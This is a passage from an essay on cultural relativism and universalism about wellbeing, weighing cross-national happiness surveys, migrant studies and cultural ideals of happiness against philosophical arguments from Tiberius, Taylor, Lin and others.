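A relativist can reply that people in these regions judge their lives by different standards. They may instead judge their lives similarly but use the numbers differently. In the OECD working paper *Comparing Happiness across the World*, Exton, Smith and Vandendriessche (2015) call this "cultural bias", an error of measurement, and contrast it with "cultural impact", where culture changes how people experience their lives.

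They used Gallup data from more than 150 countries and territories to estimate the two together. They first calculated how far each country's scores differed from those predicted by its people's circumstances. Then they tested whether surveys of cultural values, a generally positive or negative outlook, or the experiences of migrants could account for these gaps. They concluded that culture may account for about 20 per cent of the unexplained differences between countries. If the same were true of the quarter of the variation that the World Happiness Report's model leaves unexplained, culture would account for about 5 per cent of the total. *Exploring Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing in OECD Countries*, which uses a different survey, also plays down cultural differences and emphasizes health, employment and social contacts.

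These estimates probably understate the effect of culture, because the regressions count generosity and low corruption as circumstances even though a culture may have taken generations to produce them. Relativists about components also have a more basic reply, which is that two countries can have the same average score because their people meet quite different standards equally well. Culture could therefore determine the standards people use to score their lives even if it explained none of the differences in scores.

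### People who move

A nurse who moves from Harare to Toronto gets a new income, health service and neighbours, but her upbringing doesn't change. Her life satisfaction should move towards the Canadian average if it depends mostly on circumstances, and stay near the Zimbabwean average if it depends mostly on the culture she absorbed in childhood.

Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett (2016), in *Migration as a Test of the Happiness Set Point Hypothesis*, tested the idea that people return after any change to a fixed level of satisfaction, set largely by personality. They compared immigrants to Canada from up to 100 countries with people in their countries of origin. Average life evaluations in some of those countries were less than half of Canada's, yet the immigrants' evaluations were similar to those of other Canadians in average and spread. Helliwell and colleagues later extended the study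 to the United Kingdom.

Immigrants to Canada from unhappy countries are much more satisfied with their lives than people in the countries they left. According to New Canadian Media, the difference was 3.53 points for immigrants from Zimbabwe and 2.61 for those from Pakistan, but 0.45 for those from China. An earlier study of 43 source countries, which Helliwell and colleagues review, found that immigrants had closed almost the whole gap between their old country's average and Canada's.

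Other studies find that immigrants' life satisfaction still partly reflects the country they left. Hajdu and Hajdu (2015), in *The Impact of Culture on Well-Being*, compared immigrants living in the same European country and found that those born in countries with higher average satisfaction were more satisfied themselves. Claudia Senik found that French emigrants in Europe were less satisfied than average in their new countries, although the gap was smaller for those who had lived there for ten or twenty years. What Works Wellbeing, summarising research for the 2018 World Happiness Report, calls this influence a "footprint". It is easier to see among people who move between European countries, where circumstances change less, than among people who leave Zimbabwe for Canada.

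Selection could explain this pattern, because people choose whether to migrate and governments choose whom to admit. If Canada attracts unusually contented Zimbabweans, they may have been as satisfied as Canadians before they left. Helliwell and colleagues got similar results with and without various adjustments for selection. For selection alone to explain the pattern, emigrants' satisfaction before they left would also have to differ from their country's average by just as much as Canada's average does, which would be a remarkable coincidence across so many countries.

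Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing migrants with similar people who want to leave but have not. The Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* reports that, in this comparison, migrants score 9 per cent higher on average worldwide. But the gain depends on where people come from and where they go.

A lottery provides better evidence still, because chance decides who can migrate. Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Miserable Migrants?*, compared Tongans who had won and lost a lottery for places in New Zealand. The winners' material lives and mental health improved greatly, but their happiness declined. Migrants thought their welfare had risen from what they remembered of the past, but a comparison with the losers showed no change. The researchers did not ask about satisfaction with life as a whole, so their results don't contradict the Canadian findings.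 They do show that a move can be good for people on one measure and bad on another.

Even perfect data on migrants would not rule out relativism. The nurse in Toronto has changed cultures as well as circumstances, and after ten years she may judge her life by her neighbours' standards. Convergence is therefore strong evidence against a fixed personal or cultural level of satisfaction, but much weaker evidence that Canadians and Zimbabweans have the same standards.

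### When the question changes

The World Happiness Report relies on the ladder. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compares the ladder with the life satisfaction question and a question about how happy people usually feel. It uses answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, collected in the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study, which is designed to follow the same people for five years.

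The choice of question greatly affects how rich countries compare with poor ones. The correlation with GDP per person was 0.58 for the ladder, 0.05 for life satisfaction and −0.08 for happiness. (A correlation of 1 would mean that countries' scores rose exactly in line with their GDP, and 0 that they had no tendency to rise or fall with it.) Sweden came second on the ladder but ninth on life satisfaction. Indonesia, which is much poorer, came fifth on the ladder and first on the other two questions. Lomas and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the image of a ladder makes people think of power, achievement and success.

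With only 22 countries, these correlations are imprecise. The true correlation for life satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.46. In an earlier comparison using Gallup data, Helliwell and others found that the ladder and life satisfaction had very similar links with their underlying causes. Still, the fact that national wealth predicts the ladder doesn't show that it predicts every kind of subjective wellbeing.

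Within countries, money mattered on all three questions. People who felt financially secure were more satisfied with their lives, with an average correlation of 0.35, even though satisfaction had almost no link with GDP. Only about 8 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

Lomas and colleagues estimated the links separately in each country before combining them, so we can see which links hold almost everywhere. The table shows some of their results for childhood experiences, measured as differences in adult life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale. The last two columns give the estimated share of countries where the difference was larger than 0.1 points in either direction.

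| Childhood experience | Average difference | Countries where satisfaction was lower | Countries where it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair health, compared with good | −0.33 | 100% | 0% |
| Physical or sexual abuse | −0.39 | 95% | 0% |
| Feeling like an outsider in the family | −0.29 | 82% | 0% |
| Good relationship with mother | +0.21 | 0% | 86% |
| Weekly religious services, compared with none | +0.21 | 18% | 77% |
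| Divorced parents, compared with married | −0.04 | 36% | 18% |

Adults who remember being abused or excluded as children report lower satisfaction nearly everywhere, while the results for attending religious services as a child and for parents' divorce depend more on the country. People who are unhappy now may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, but that would not easily explain why some links are so much more uniform across countries than others.

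The link between adult circumstances and wellbeing also varies by country. On average, retired people were the most satisfied and people looking for work the least, but in Kenya and Tanzania retired people did worse than people looking for work on at least one of the three questions. Satisfaction tended to rise in later life, but in Israel, Poland and Tanzania wellbeing fell steadily with age. A universalist about causes can explain some of these exceptions. For example, retirement may be pleasant in countries where people have pensions and frightening where they don't, because financial security matters in both.

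### From correlate to component

Suppose that some good, G, goes with higher life satisfaction in every country. To get from this to the conclusion that G is part of wellbeing everywhere, a universalist might argue as follows:

1. People who have G give higher scores in every country.
2. So having G raises people's scores in every country.
3. The scores measure how well people's lives go.
4. So having G makes lives go better in every country.
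5. So G is part of a good life in every country.

The step from (1) to (2) needs evidence about causes, for example from lotteries or studies that follow people over time. Premise (3) needs a theory of wellbeing, and the comparison of Sweden with Indonesia shows how much can depend on which score best fits the theory. Someone who accepts (1) to (4) need not accept (5), because something can cause lives to go better everywhere without itself being part of what makes a life good.

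Money is the clearest example of a shared correlate that need not be a component of a good life. Within countries around the world, richer people tend to be more satisfied with their lives, yet few people think that having money is itself part of living well. Money is useful for almost any purpose, whether a pilgrimage, a daughter's wedding or a sailing boat, so it would be a shared correlate even if people's ideas of a good life had nothing in common. The same could be true of health, safety and education. We should therefore expect shared correlates if universalism about components is true, but also if it is false and people everywhere need similar means to different ends.

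Researchers already classify the same correlates differently. In the World Happiness Report, healthy life expectancy helps explain how people rate their lives. The Global Flourishing Study uses a framework by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which health is one of the domains of flourishing, alongside happiness and life satisfaction. The correlation of 0.41 between physical health and life satisfaction in Lomas and colleagues' data doesn't show which framework is right.

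The parts of a good life also don't have to correlate more strongly with life satisfaction than things that are only means to a good life. VanderWeele counts character as a domain of flourishing in its own right and includes financial security mainly as a means of keeping the other goods. Yet financial security had a correlation of 0.35 with life satisfaction, higher than either of the character questions, on doing good (0.33) and delaying gratification (0.27).

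To decide whether something is a component of wellbeing, we have to ask whether it would still matter if it made no difference to the survey score. Imagine two men who are equally satisfied with their lives and equally cheerful. One has loyal friends. The other's friends despise him and are kind to him only for his money, but he never finds out. Anyone who thinks the second man's life is going worse believes real friendship is part of wellbeing, and a survey of the two men's satisfaction could not show whether that belief is true.

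## The relativist case from differing ideals of happiness

The surveys behind the universalist case mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or how close they are to the best life they can imagine. Many cultural psychologists think these questions, especially the one about satisfaction, reflect a Western idea of happiness. If people elsewhere hope for something other than satisfaction, or for less of it, their scores measure how well they have met a goal they don't hold.

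### Independent and interdependent selves

The argument begins with cultural differences in how people see themselves. In *Culture and the Self* (1991), the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished an independent self, defined by a person's own abilities, tastes and goals, from an interdependent self, defined mainly by relationships, such as being a daughter, a colleague or a neighbour. Everyone sees themselves in both ways to some extent. But Markus and Kitayama argued that growing up in the United States or western Europe encourages people more to stand out, while growing up in Japan, China and many other places encourages them more to fit in.

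People with different selves will tend to aim at different things. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* quotes Kitayama and two colleagues, who write that in individualistic cultures happiness is "typically construed as a personal achievement". In Japan it is "more socially anchored", and people find it in harmony and mutual sympathy. Suppose an office worker in Ohio and one in Osaka both win promotions that their friends wanted. On this account, the American can enjoy her success as her own, while the Japanese worker's happiness depends more on how her friends take the news.

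A questionnaire can favour one of these ideals. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which psychologists use most, has five statements, including "So far you have gotten the important things you want in life". Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida (2015) wrote a scale to measure what they call interdependent happiness, which consists of getting on well with others, feeling calm, and being about as well off as the people around you. On one of its nine items, people rate how far they believe they are as happy as those around them. A man who got everything he wanted, but whose brothers no longer speak to him because of how he got it, would score high on the first scale and low on the second.

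*Happiness Meanders* (Krys, Teyssier and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that used both scales in 48 countries. Researchers usually find that people in individualistic countries are happier. The survey team suspected that this link would weaken or even reverse if they measured happiness in more collectivist terms.

Some cultural psychologists go further and make claims about what wellbeing consists of. Xie, Mao and Leong (2026), in *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, criticise Western theories for treating relationships as a resource that helps individuals do well. They argue that in the Confucian tradition, a son who carries out his duties to his parents is already living well, whether or not this makes him feel satisfied. They define relational wellbeing as belonging, fulfilling one's roles, keeping the peace with others and taking part in a moral community.

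This criticism is fair to much of psychology but less fair to Western thought as a whole, since philosophers who defend objective lists regularly include friendship. Xie and colleagues think that both kinds of wellbeing matter everywhere and that cultures differ in how much they emphasize each, so they deny that East and West have opposite models.

### How much happiness people would choose

Economists often assume that people want as much of a good thing as they can get. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested this assumption in two large surveys. They expected people to choose less in holistic cultures, their term for cultures shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. People in these cultures, they argue, tend to think that good and bad depend on each other, as in the Chinese idea of yin and yang, and that happiness and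 unhappiness alternate. They also see themselves as closely tied to others, so they may find it immature to want the most for themselves.

The first survey had 2,392 participants in nine regions. Hornsey and colleagues counted China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic, and Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States as non-holistic. Participants said how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose for themselves, on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". They also gave the IQ they would choose and how long they would like to live, with and without a pill for eternal youth.

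The second survey repeated the questions in 27 nations. The paper's abstract lists 6,239 participants, but the final sample was 5,650, which excludes people who failed an attention check. The table shows averages for the first two rows and medians for the others.

| What people would choose | Holistic, first survey | Other, first survey | Holistic, second survey | Other, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
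| Five goods for oneself (0–100) | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Years of life | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Years of life with eternal youth | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

In both surveys, people in holistic cultures chose lower levels of all five goods. After Hornsey and colleagues adjusted for differences between countries and for people's age, sex, income, education and politics, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations in the first survey and 0.39 in the second. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If we picked one person at random from each, the person from the holistic culture would have the higher ideals about two times in five.

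People in other cultures don't usually want maximum happiness either. Fewer than one participant in ten in the first survey chose 100 for happiness, though more than a third did for health. Some who chose less than 100 for happiness may have been thinking more about sadness, because the question makes people give up one to have more of the other. A widow may want to have grieved for her husband without wanting to be less happy the rest of the time.

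People in some countries avoid the ends of any scale, which could produce the same pattern. Hornsey and colleagues give three replies. First, the difference also appeared when people wrote in their own numbers for ideal IQ and lifespan. Second, people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by the paper's definition, had some of the highest ideals. Third, the two groups had similar ideals for society on nine questions about topics such as equality, crime and friendliness, where avoiding the ends of the scale should also have shown up. The third reply is the most convincing, since the difference in IQ was small and uncertain in the second survey.

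The similar ideals for society don't show that cultures disagree only about what individuals should want for themselves. None of the nine questions asked how happy people in an ideal society would be, so we can't tell whether someone who would choose 70 for herself would choose more for everyone else. Hornsey and colleagues add that participants may have found it harder to imagine a perfect society than a perfect life, which would have made their answers less precise.

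Their results fit less well with the theory of independent and interdependent selves. If interdependence made people want less for themselves, people in collectivist countries should have had lower ideals, but in both surveys a country's collectivism made no detectable difference to its people's ideals. Hornsey and colleagues think holistic thinking explains the gap better, but they grouped countries by religious and philosophical tradition and did not measure how anyone thought. Ideals also varied a lot within the groups. In the second survey, China averaged 79 and South Korea 64, while Germany and Sweden, which were not classed as holistic, fell between them at 72 and 74.

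### How satisfied a perfect person would be

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Psychologists do most of their research in these societies.

They contrast two models of subjective wellbeing. In the narrow model, subjective wellbeing consists of life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and the absence of unpleasant ones, and anything else matters only if it improves these. In the broad model, which they favour, happiness is one component along with meaning, harmony and spirituality, and people and cultures combine them in different proportions. Suppose the engineer who stayed near her parents is often tired and only fairly satisfied, but finds looking after them deeply meaningful. Her subjective wellbeing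 is mediocre on the narrow model but may be high on the broad one.

Krys and colleagues analysed two surveys with 19,986 participants in more than 60 countries to find out how much happiness people consider ideal. One, published by Ed Diener and colleagues in 2000, covered 41 countries. The other, from the Happiness Meanders project, covered 49. In both, participants filled in the Satisfaction with Life Scale twice, once for themselves and once as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would.

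People in countries with higher ideals were also more satisfied with their own lives, so Krys and colleagues compared countries after adjusting for actual satisfaction. People from richer, better educated and more individualistic countries still thought the perfect person would be more satisfied. With the surveys combined, ideal satisfaction had a correlation of 0.41 with GDP per person, 0.56 with average years of schooling, about 0.45 with each of two measures of individualism, and 0.33 with democracy.

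In Germany and Iceland, about 85 per cent of participants thought that the ideal was to be at least "very happy". In Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan, at least 70 per cent chose a lower ideal. Such differences affect how we should read international comparisons. According to Krys and colleagues, the OECD told the Japanese government to address its students' low life satisfaction, although the students' scores were above the middle of the scale and their ideals may have been modest too.

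Krys and colleagues accept that people everywhere want to be happy. In the 49-country survey, 97 per cent of participants thought it ideal to be at least a little happy, though only about 15 per cent chose the maximum. More than 70 per cent set the ideal above their own level of happiness, but participants differed over how high to set it.

### Whose ideal the answers describe

Participants may not want to be the person they describe as perfect. A Japanese student might think a perfect person is never quite satisfied, because they always try to improve, and still wish to be more satisfied herself. Psychologists distinguish the "ideal self", which people hope to become, from the "ought self", which they feel obliged to be. Krys and colleagues accept that they don't know which of these their participants had in mind. Hornsey and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people what they would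 choose for themselves, and still found a difference between cultures.

Measured in standard deviations, the contrast is also smaller between individuals than between country averages. Krys and colleagues report a gap of 1.93 standard deviations between northwestern Europe and the other countries, but they calculated it from the averages of 49 countries, which vary much less than individuals do. The gap was 0.94 points on a nine-point scale. Individual answers in the same survey had a standard deviation of 1.86 points, according to Krys, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *Family First*, so the gap between individuals was about half a standard deviation.

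That paper also gives averages for individual countries, and some of them don't fit the WEIRD label well. The average ideal in Australia was 5.5, close to Nigeria's (5.5) and Bhutan's (5.4) and well below the overall average of 6.7. The United States was also slightly below the overall average. High ideals of satisfaction seem to be more typical of northwestern Europe than of WEIRD societies in general.

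The two sets of surveys also differ on which countries have high ideals. Mexicans and Brazilians chose the most for themselves in Hornsey and colleagues' second survey, and Germans came fifth from the bottom. In the survey that Krys and colleagues used, Germans were among those who idealized happiness most, and Brazilians were below average. Hornsey and colleagues combined happiness with health, freedom and other goods, which may explain some of the difference. But if Germans have high ideals on one question and low ones on another, neither question is a simple measure of how much happiness they want.

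Response habits are a weaker objection here. Krys and colleagues point out that people in WEIRD societies choose extreme answers less often than most, so this habit should have lowered the ideals reported in northwestern Europe.

We also can't infer much about individuals from correlations between countries. People drink more alcohol in countries with higher ideals of happiness, for example, but the drinkers may not be the people with high ideals. That link also disappeared when Krys and colleagues controlled for how WEIRD each country was. They warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from country-level data, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. The same caution applies to one of their arguments for the broad model, that people in more satisfied countries report less meaning in their lives (a correlation of −0.33). Within each of those countries, the people with the most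 meaningful lives could still be the most satisfied.

### Why ideals might differ

Krys and colleagues suggest that northwestern Europeans came to idealize happiness because their ancestors lived in easier conditions. The Gulf Stream gives the region mild, wet winters. Paris, for example, is further north than Vladivostok but has much warmer winters. Longer growing seasons and fewer diseases let people think about more than survival. In the combined data, ideals of happiness were higher in countries with cool, rainy climates and navigable water (a correlation of 0.53 after allowing for actual satisfaction), and in those with less disease (0.41) and fewer natural disasters (0.34).

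This explanation is speculative. The countries of northwestern Europe share much besides their weather, including centuries of trade, Christianity and Enlightenment philosophy, so they don't provide many independent tests of it. Krys and colleagues themselves mention John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism and the right to pursue happiness in the American Declaration of Independence. Any of these could have produced high ideals of happiness without the Gulf Stream's influence. If the explanation is right, universalists can argue that people in harder places aim lower only because they have learned not to expect much.

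People's stated reasons for being wary of happiness are more informative. Krys and colleagues describe research by Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers, who found four such beliefs, mostly outside WEIRD cultures:

- Being happy makes it more likely that something bad will happen.
- Being happy makes someone a worse person.
- Being happy is bad for the happy person and for others.
- Pursuing happiness is bad for others.

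Someone who holds the first belief may care only about happiness, since a sensible hedonist who thinks great joy brings misfortune will settle for moderate joy. In that case the disagreement is about causes, and evidence could in principle settle it. The second belief is different if "worse" means morally worse, because people are then giving up some happiness for another good. Krys and colleagues give a similar example from Islamic thought, in which happiness may distract people from the right path.

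Low ideals of happiness therefore don't show by themselves that the broad model is correct. They would support it if people said they would give up happiness for meaning or harmony even when doing so wouldn't make them happier later. Neither the question about a perfect person nor Hornsey and colleagues' questions gave people that choice.

### Excitement and calm

Cultures may also idealize different kinds of pleasant feeling. In 2006, the psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues proposed affect valuation theory. They distinguish how people feel ("actual affect") from how they would like to feel ("ideal affect"), and claim that culture influences ideal affect more. Participants say how often they feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, and how often they would ideally like to. Because the question is about participants' own feelings, it avoids the doubts about the "perfect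 person".

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets from the two decades up to 2023, with more than 31,000 participants. As the theory predicts, cultures differed more in how people wanted to feel than in how they felt. European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did, and the difference lasted throughout the period.

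A survey that measured pleasant feelings only by asking how often people felt excited or enthusiastic would therefore miss much of what many East Asians hope to feel. But a universalist can accept this. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, so a hedonist will count both, whichever people prefer. In Tsai and colleagues' original studies, people in every cultural group also wanted to feel more pleasant than unpleasant emotion, and to feel better than they actually did.

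The usual explanation for the preference for calm is that excitement can disturb relationships, which interdependent people want to protect. Latin Americans don't fit the simplest version of this explanation. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, they value excitement over calm because lively displays of emotion help people form relationships. People in both regions may therefore want good relationships but have different customs for achieving them. In that case, the difference between valuing excitement and valuing calm is more like the difference between shaking hands and bowing than a disagreement about what makes a life good.

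Ideals also change. Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans came to value calm more over the two decades, and that East Asian groups differed among themselves. If a culture's ideals determine what is good for its members, relativists have to say whether calm became better for European Americans as they valued it more.

### Happiness shared with other people

The 49-country survey tested whether people in some cultures prefer shared happiness to individual satisfaction. Participants rated how satisfied and how interdependently happy a perfect person would be, and how satisfied that person's family would be. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for some of the countries in *Family First*.

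| Country | Own life satisfaction | Own interdependent happiness | Family's life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.67 | 7.57 | 7.85 |
| Switzerland | 7.50 | 7.19 | 7.69 |
| United States | 6.57 | 6.75 | 6.93 |
| China | 6.49 | 6.95 | 6.93 |
| Brazil | 6.12 | 6.08 | 6.38 |
| Taiwan | 5.93 | 6.36 | 6.61 |
| Bhutan | 5.37 | 5.89 | 5.78 |
| Average of all 49 | 6.71 | 6.74 | 6.94 |

Participants in China, Taiwan and Bhutan idealized interdependent happiness more than satisfaction, while those in Austria and Switzerland did the reverse, as the theory of independent and interdependent selves predicts. But the Austrians and Swiss also set higher ideals for interdependent happiness than the Chinese did. The ideal that cultural psychologists associate with East Asia therefore appeals to Austrians and Swiss too, unless they simply give higher ratings in general. *Lay Definitions of Happiness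 across Nations* likewise reports that people put inner harmony and connection with others first when they define happiness.

The results for families are even more uniform. Krys and colleagues subtracted each participant's ideal for personal satisfaction from their ideal for the family, which removed most of the effect of national habits in using the scale. On average, participants in 48 of the 49 countries thought the family's happiness was more important than personal satisfaction. The exception was Ghana, where there was almost no difference. The average effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the largest was 0.48, in Taiwan. A participant's country accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in these answers.

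Individualism did not explain even that 2 per cent well. Americans and Canadians also put family first, and by a wider margin than Brazilians did. Krys and colleagues had more success with "relational mobility", how easily people in a society can choose new relationships and leave old ones. Participants favoured the family more where mobility was low, perhaps because people who can't easily leave an unhappy family have more reason to care whether it is happy. The correlation was about −0.45, but they had mobility figures for only 22 countries.

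Relativists might have expected the choice between oneself and one's family to divide cultures more than almost any other. The near-agreement suggests that people in many countries would recognise the view of the engineer's neighbour, who said that a good daughter stays. But they wouldn't necessarily make the same choice as the engineer. Most participants in the survey were students, and Krys and colleagues note that people may be more selfish in what they want than in what they idealize.

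Psychologists have also become less confident that selves come in two kinds, independent and interdependent. The *Happiness Meanders* survey measured eight dimensions, such as self-reliance against dependence on others, and self-expression against harmony. A woman may rely on nobody for money but avoid any argument at dinner, which would make her independent on one dimension and interdependent on another. The data are public, but nobody has yet worked out how the eight dimensions relate to the kinds of individual and family happiness that the survey measured. The cultural psychologists' argument depends on a link between different selves and different kinds of happiness, and until someone does this work, the evidence for that link will come largely from comparisons between Americans and East Asians.

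## Whether a culture's ideals decide what is good for its members

People can idealize lives that are bad for them, so a relativist about the components of wellbeing needs an argument that connects a culture's ideals with what is good for its members.

### The argument from disagreement

The simplest argument goes as follows:

1. Cultures have different ideals of the good life.
2. If a single standard applied to everyone, cultures would agree on it by now.
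3. So no single standard applies to everyone.
4. If no single standard applies to everyone, each culture's ideals decide what is good for its members.
5. So each culture's ideals decide what is good for its members.

Premise (2) is doubtful because people can disagree for a long time about questions that have answers. Doctors in Victorian London argued over whether cholera spread through foul air or dirty water, and it spread through dirty water whatever they believed. A relativist may reply that doctors could trace cholera to a particular pump, whereas nobody can find comparable evidence about what makes a life good. But some ideals rest on beliefs that evidence could test, such as the belief that great happiness brings misfortune. We don't know how much cultures would still disagree about ideals if they agreed about all such facts.

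Premise (4) is also weak, because it gives no reason to think that a culture's ideals decide what is good for its members. If there is no single standard, perhaps each person's own values decide what is good for her, or perhaps nothing does.

In *Cultural Differences and Philosophical Accounts of Well-Being* (2004), the philosopher Valerie Tiberius responds to psychologists who infer from cultural differences that no notion of wellbeing applies universally. She separates the formal analysis of wellbeing, which explains what it is for something to be good for a person, from substantive accounts of which things are good for people. She argues that the differences psychologists have found do not undermine the formal analysis and affect substantive accounts less directly than we might assume.

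Suppose that something is good for a person if she would want it for herself when fully informed. A survey showing that Danes and Koreans want different things would not count against this analysis. It also would not show what is good for either group unless the respondents were fully informed.

### The argument from the culturally formed self

A better argument starts from how people come to have a sense of who they are. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people understand who they are partly through their sense of what is worth doing, which they work out in a language they learn from others. A relativist can build on this:

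1. What is good for a person depends on who she understands herself to be.
2. Her culture forms this understanding.
3. Different cultures form different kinds of self.
4. So different things are good for people in different cultures, and their cultures decide which.

Suppose a man thinks of himself first as an eldest son. A counsellor who tells him to forget his parents and work out what he really wants is asking him to ignore much of what he cares about.

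The psychologist John Chambers Christopher, one of the people Tiberius was responding to, argues that Western research on wellbeing takes an individualist ideal for granted. For instance, a questionnaire may give a higher score to people who trust their own opinions when everyone else disagrees. In an interview with the Geisel School of Medicine, *Making a Case for Critical Cultural Awareness*, Christopher says that cultural assumptions also affect how clinicians understand wellbeing and mental illness. Smith, who builds on Taylor's work, similarly finds that although psychotherapists rarely tell patients how to live, the aims of therapy promote ideas about living well that are rooted in the modern West.

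This is a serious criticism of psychologists, but it doesn't establish relativism. A biased questionnaire is a reason to write a fairer one. And a culture can form a person without deciding what is good for him. If a boy's culture teaches him that crying is shameful, it helps to form his self, but his shame may be one of the things that make his life go badly. Taylor himself thought that some judgments about what is worthwhile are right or wrong by standards independent of our desires and choices. He supports the first two premises much more than the claim that cultures decide what is good for their members.

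### The argument from people's own values

Subjectivists about wellbeing hold that something is good for a person only if she has some favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting or valuing it. Peter Railton gave the classic reason in 1986, arguing that a theory on which a person's own good could leave her completely cold would be "intolerably alienated" (quoted in James Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*). Tiberius and DeYoung (2022) add in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* that subjectivist theories explain why people tend to be motivated to pursue what is good for them.

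Subjectivism seems to lead to relativism quite easily:

1. A person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values.
2. People get many of their values from their culture.
3. Cultures teach different values.
4. So different lives are good for people in different cultures.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, but a universalist can accept its conclusion. We can write premise (1) as

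wellbeing = F(the person's values, the person's life)

where F measures how far the life fulfils the values. The values differ between cultures, but F is the same for everyone, so the view is a form of parametric universalism. It fails Harman's test for relativism, because premise (1) is a more basic standard that applies to everyone. The argument makes the content of a good life relative, under a universal principle.

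The argument also doesn't imply that culture determines what is good for anyone, since a woman's culture is only one cause of her values, along with her parents, her temperament and the books she has read.

### Does one theory have to fit everyone?

A relativist could instead say that different theories are true in different cultures. For example, hedonism might be true of Danes, while a good life for Koreans might consist in fulfilling their roles. This conflicts with invariabilism, the view that a single theory fits every being whose life can go well or badly. Lin (2018) argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* that we should accept this view even though such beings differ greatly in their natures and capacities.

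Lin adds that invariabilism rules out many theories. It can be a problem for subjectivists as well as relativists. For example, if newborn babies can be well or badly off but don't yet value anything, then not every being that has a welfare can have a wellbeing that consists in fulfilling its values.

Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, seems to take the opposite side but defines invariabilism differently, as the view that anything good for someone in itself in one context must be good in every other. Fletcher thinks this is false of both pleasure and knowledge. Pleasure based on a false belief, like that of a man whose friends secretly despise him, may not make a life better. Someone dying after a lonely and miserable life seems to gain nothing from learning that gorillas cannot swim.

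Fletcher also says that rejecting invariabilism in this sense doesn't prevent philosophers from finding general principles about wellbeing. So something might be good for people in one culture but not in another, as Fletcher allows, while a single theory explains why, as Lin requires. A strict cultural relativist has to deny that a single theory explains the difference.

Cultural relativism about well-being has difficulty with people who move between cultures. If different theories are true of Zimbabweans and Canadians, then at some point after a nurse from Harare settles in Toronto, a new theory becomes true of her. The relativist has to say when. If the change happens when she starts to think of herself as Canadian, her own attitudes determine what is good for her.

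### Which of a person's values count

Tiberius later developed her own subjectivist theory, the value fulfilment theory. On her page *Books & Papers*, she writes that wellbeing consists in fulfilling "our appropriate values over time". According to *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, to value something is to have certain desires and feelings about it and to judge that it is good in some way. On this account, values are appropriate if they suit the person's desires and emotions, if she endorses them on reflection, and if she can fulfil them together over time.

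Suppose a man has learned from his father that only a soldier's life is worth living, but he dreads every day in the barracks. He may sincerely judge that soldiering is best, and his whole village may agree, but the value doesn't suit him. Criticism of a person's values has to come from within the person, such as from their feelings or other things they care about. Tiberius doesn't compare anyone's values with a fixed list of goods, and in a paper with Colin DeYoung she stresses that each person may have their own list.

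In *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that the standards for success also vary from person to person and can change over time. Two women who both value being a good mother may therefore have to do quite different things to succeed.

On this theory, a culture's ideals are only evidence about what is good for its members, many of whom will share those ideals.

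The theory has some uncomfortable implications. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it allows that under certain conditions life could go well for someone who spends it counting blades of grass, or even for a contented slave. The theory also has trouble with people whose depression leaves them valuing nothing. Tiberius says their lives go badly, but they have no values that their lives could fail to fulfil. The review suggests that such a person's emotional nature may include a basic need to care about something. If so, at least one need matters whatever a person values, which brings the theory closer to the universalist argument from needs.

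### Dissenters, mixed cultures and reformers

The soldier's son might keep his doubts to himself, but a dissenter openly rejects what her culture prizes. Suppose a young woman grows up where people think a good daughter obeys her parents and stays at home. She wants to study engineering in another city, has thought about it for years, and is miserable at home. If her culture's ideals decide what is good for her, staying is better for her, even if she never comes to see any value in it.

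Relativists can reply that she would lose a lot by leaving. Joshanloo, Van de Vliert and Jose write that people's wellbeing depends partly on whether they can live by the values their culture emphasizes. This may well be true, since a daughter who leaves may lose her family's help and her neighbours' respect. But universalists can accept it, because it is about what causes wellbeing. To separate the two views, we have to imagine that she could leave without losing anyone's love or respect. A strict relativist must say that staying would still be better for her.

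A relativist might also say that the culture has other ideals. The daughter's grandmother may have taught her that learning is a duty, and the daughter can appeal to that. Most cultures do have competing ideals, but then they don't settle what is good for her, and someone has to choose between obedience and learning. If the daughter's own reflection determines which is better for her, the relativist has become a subjectivist.

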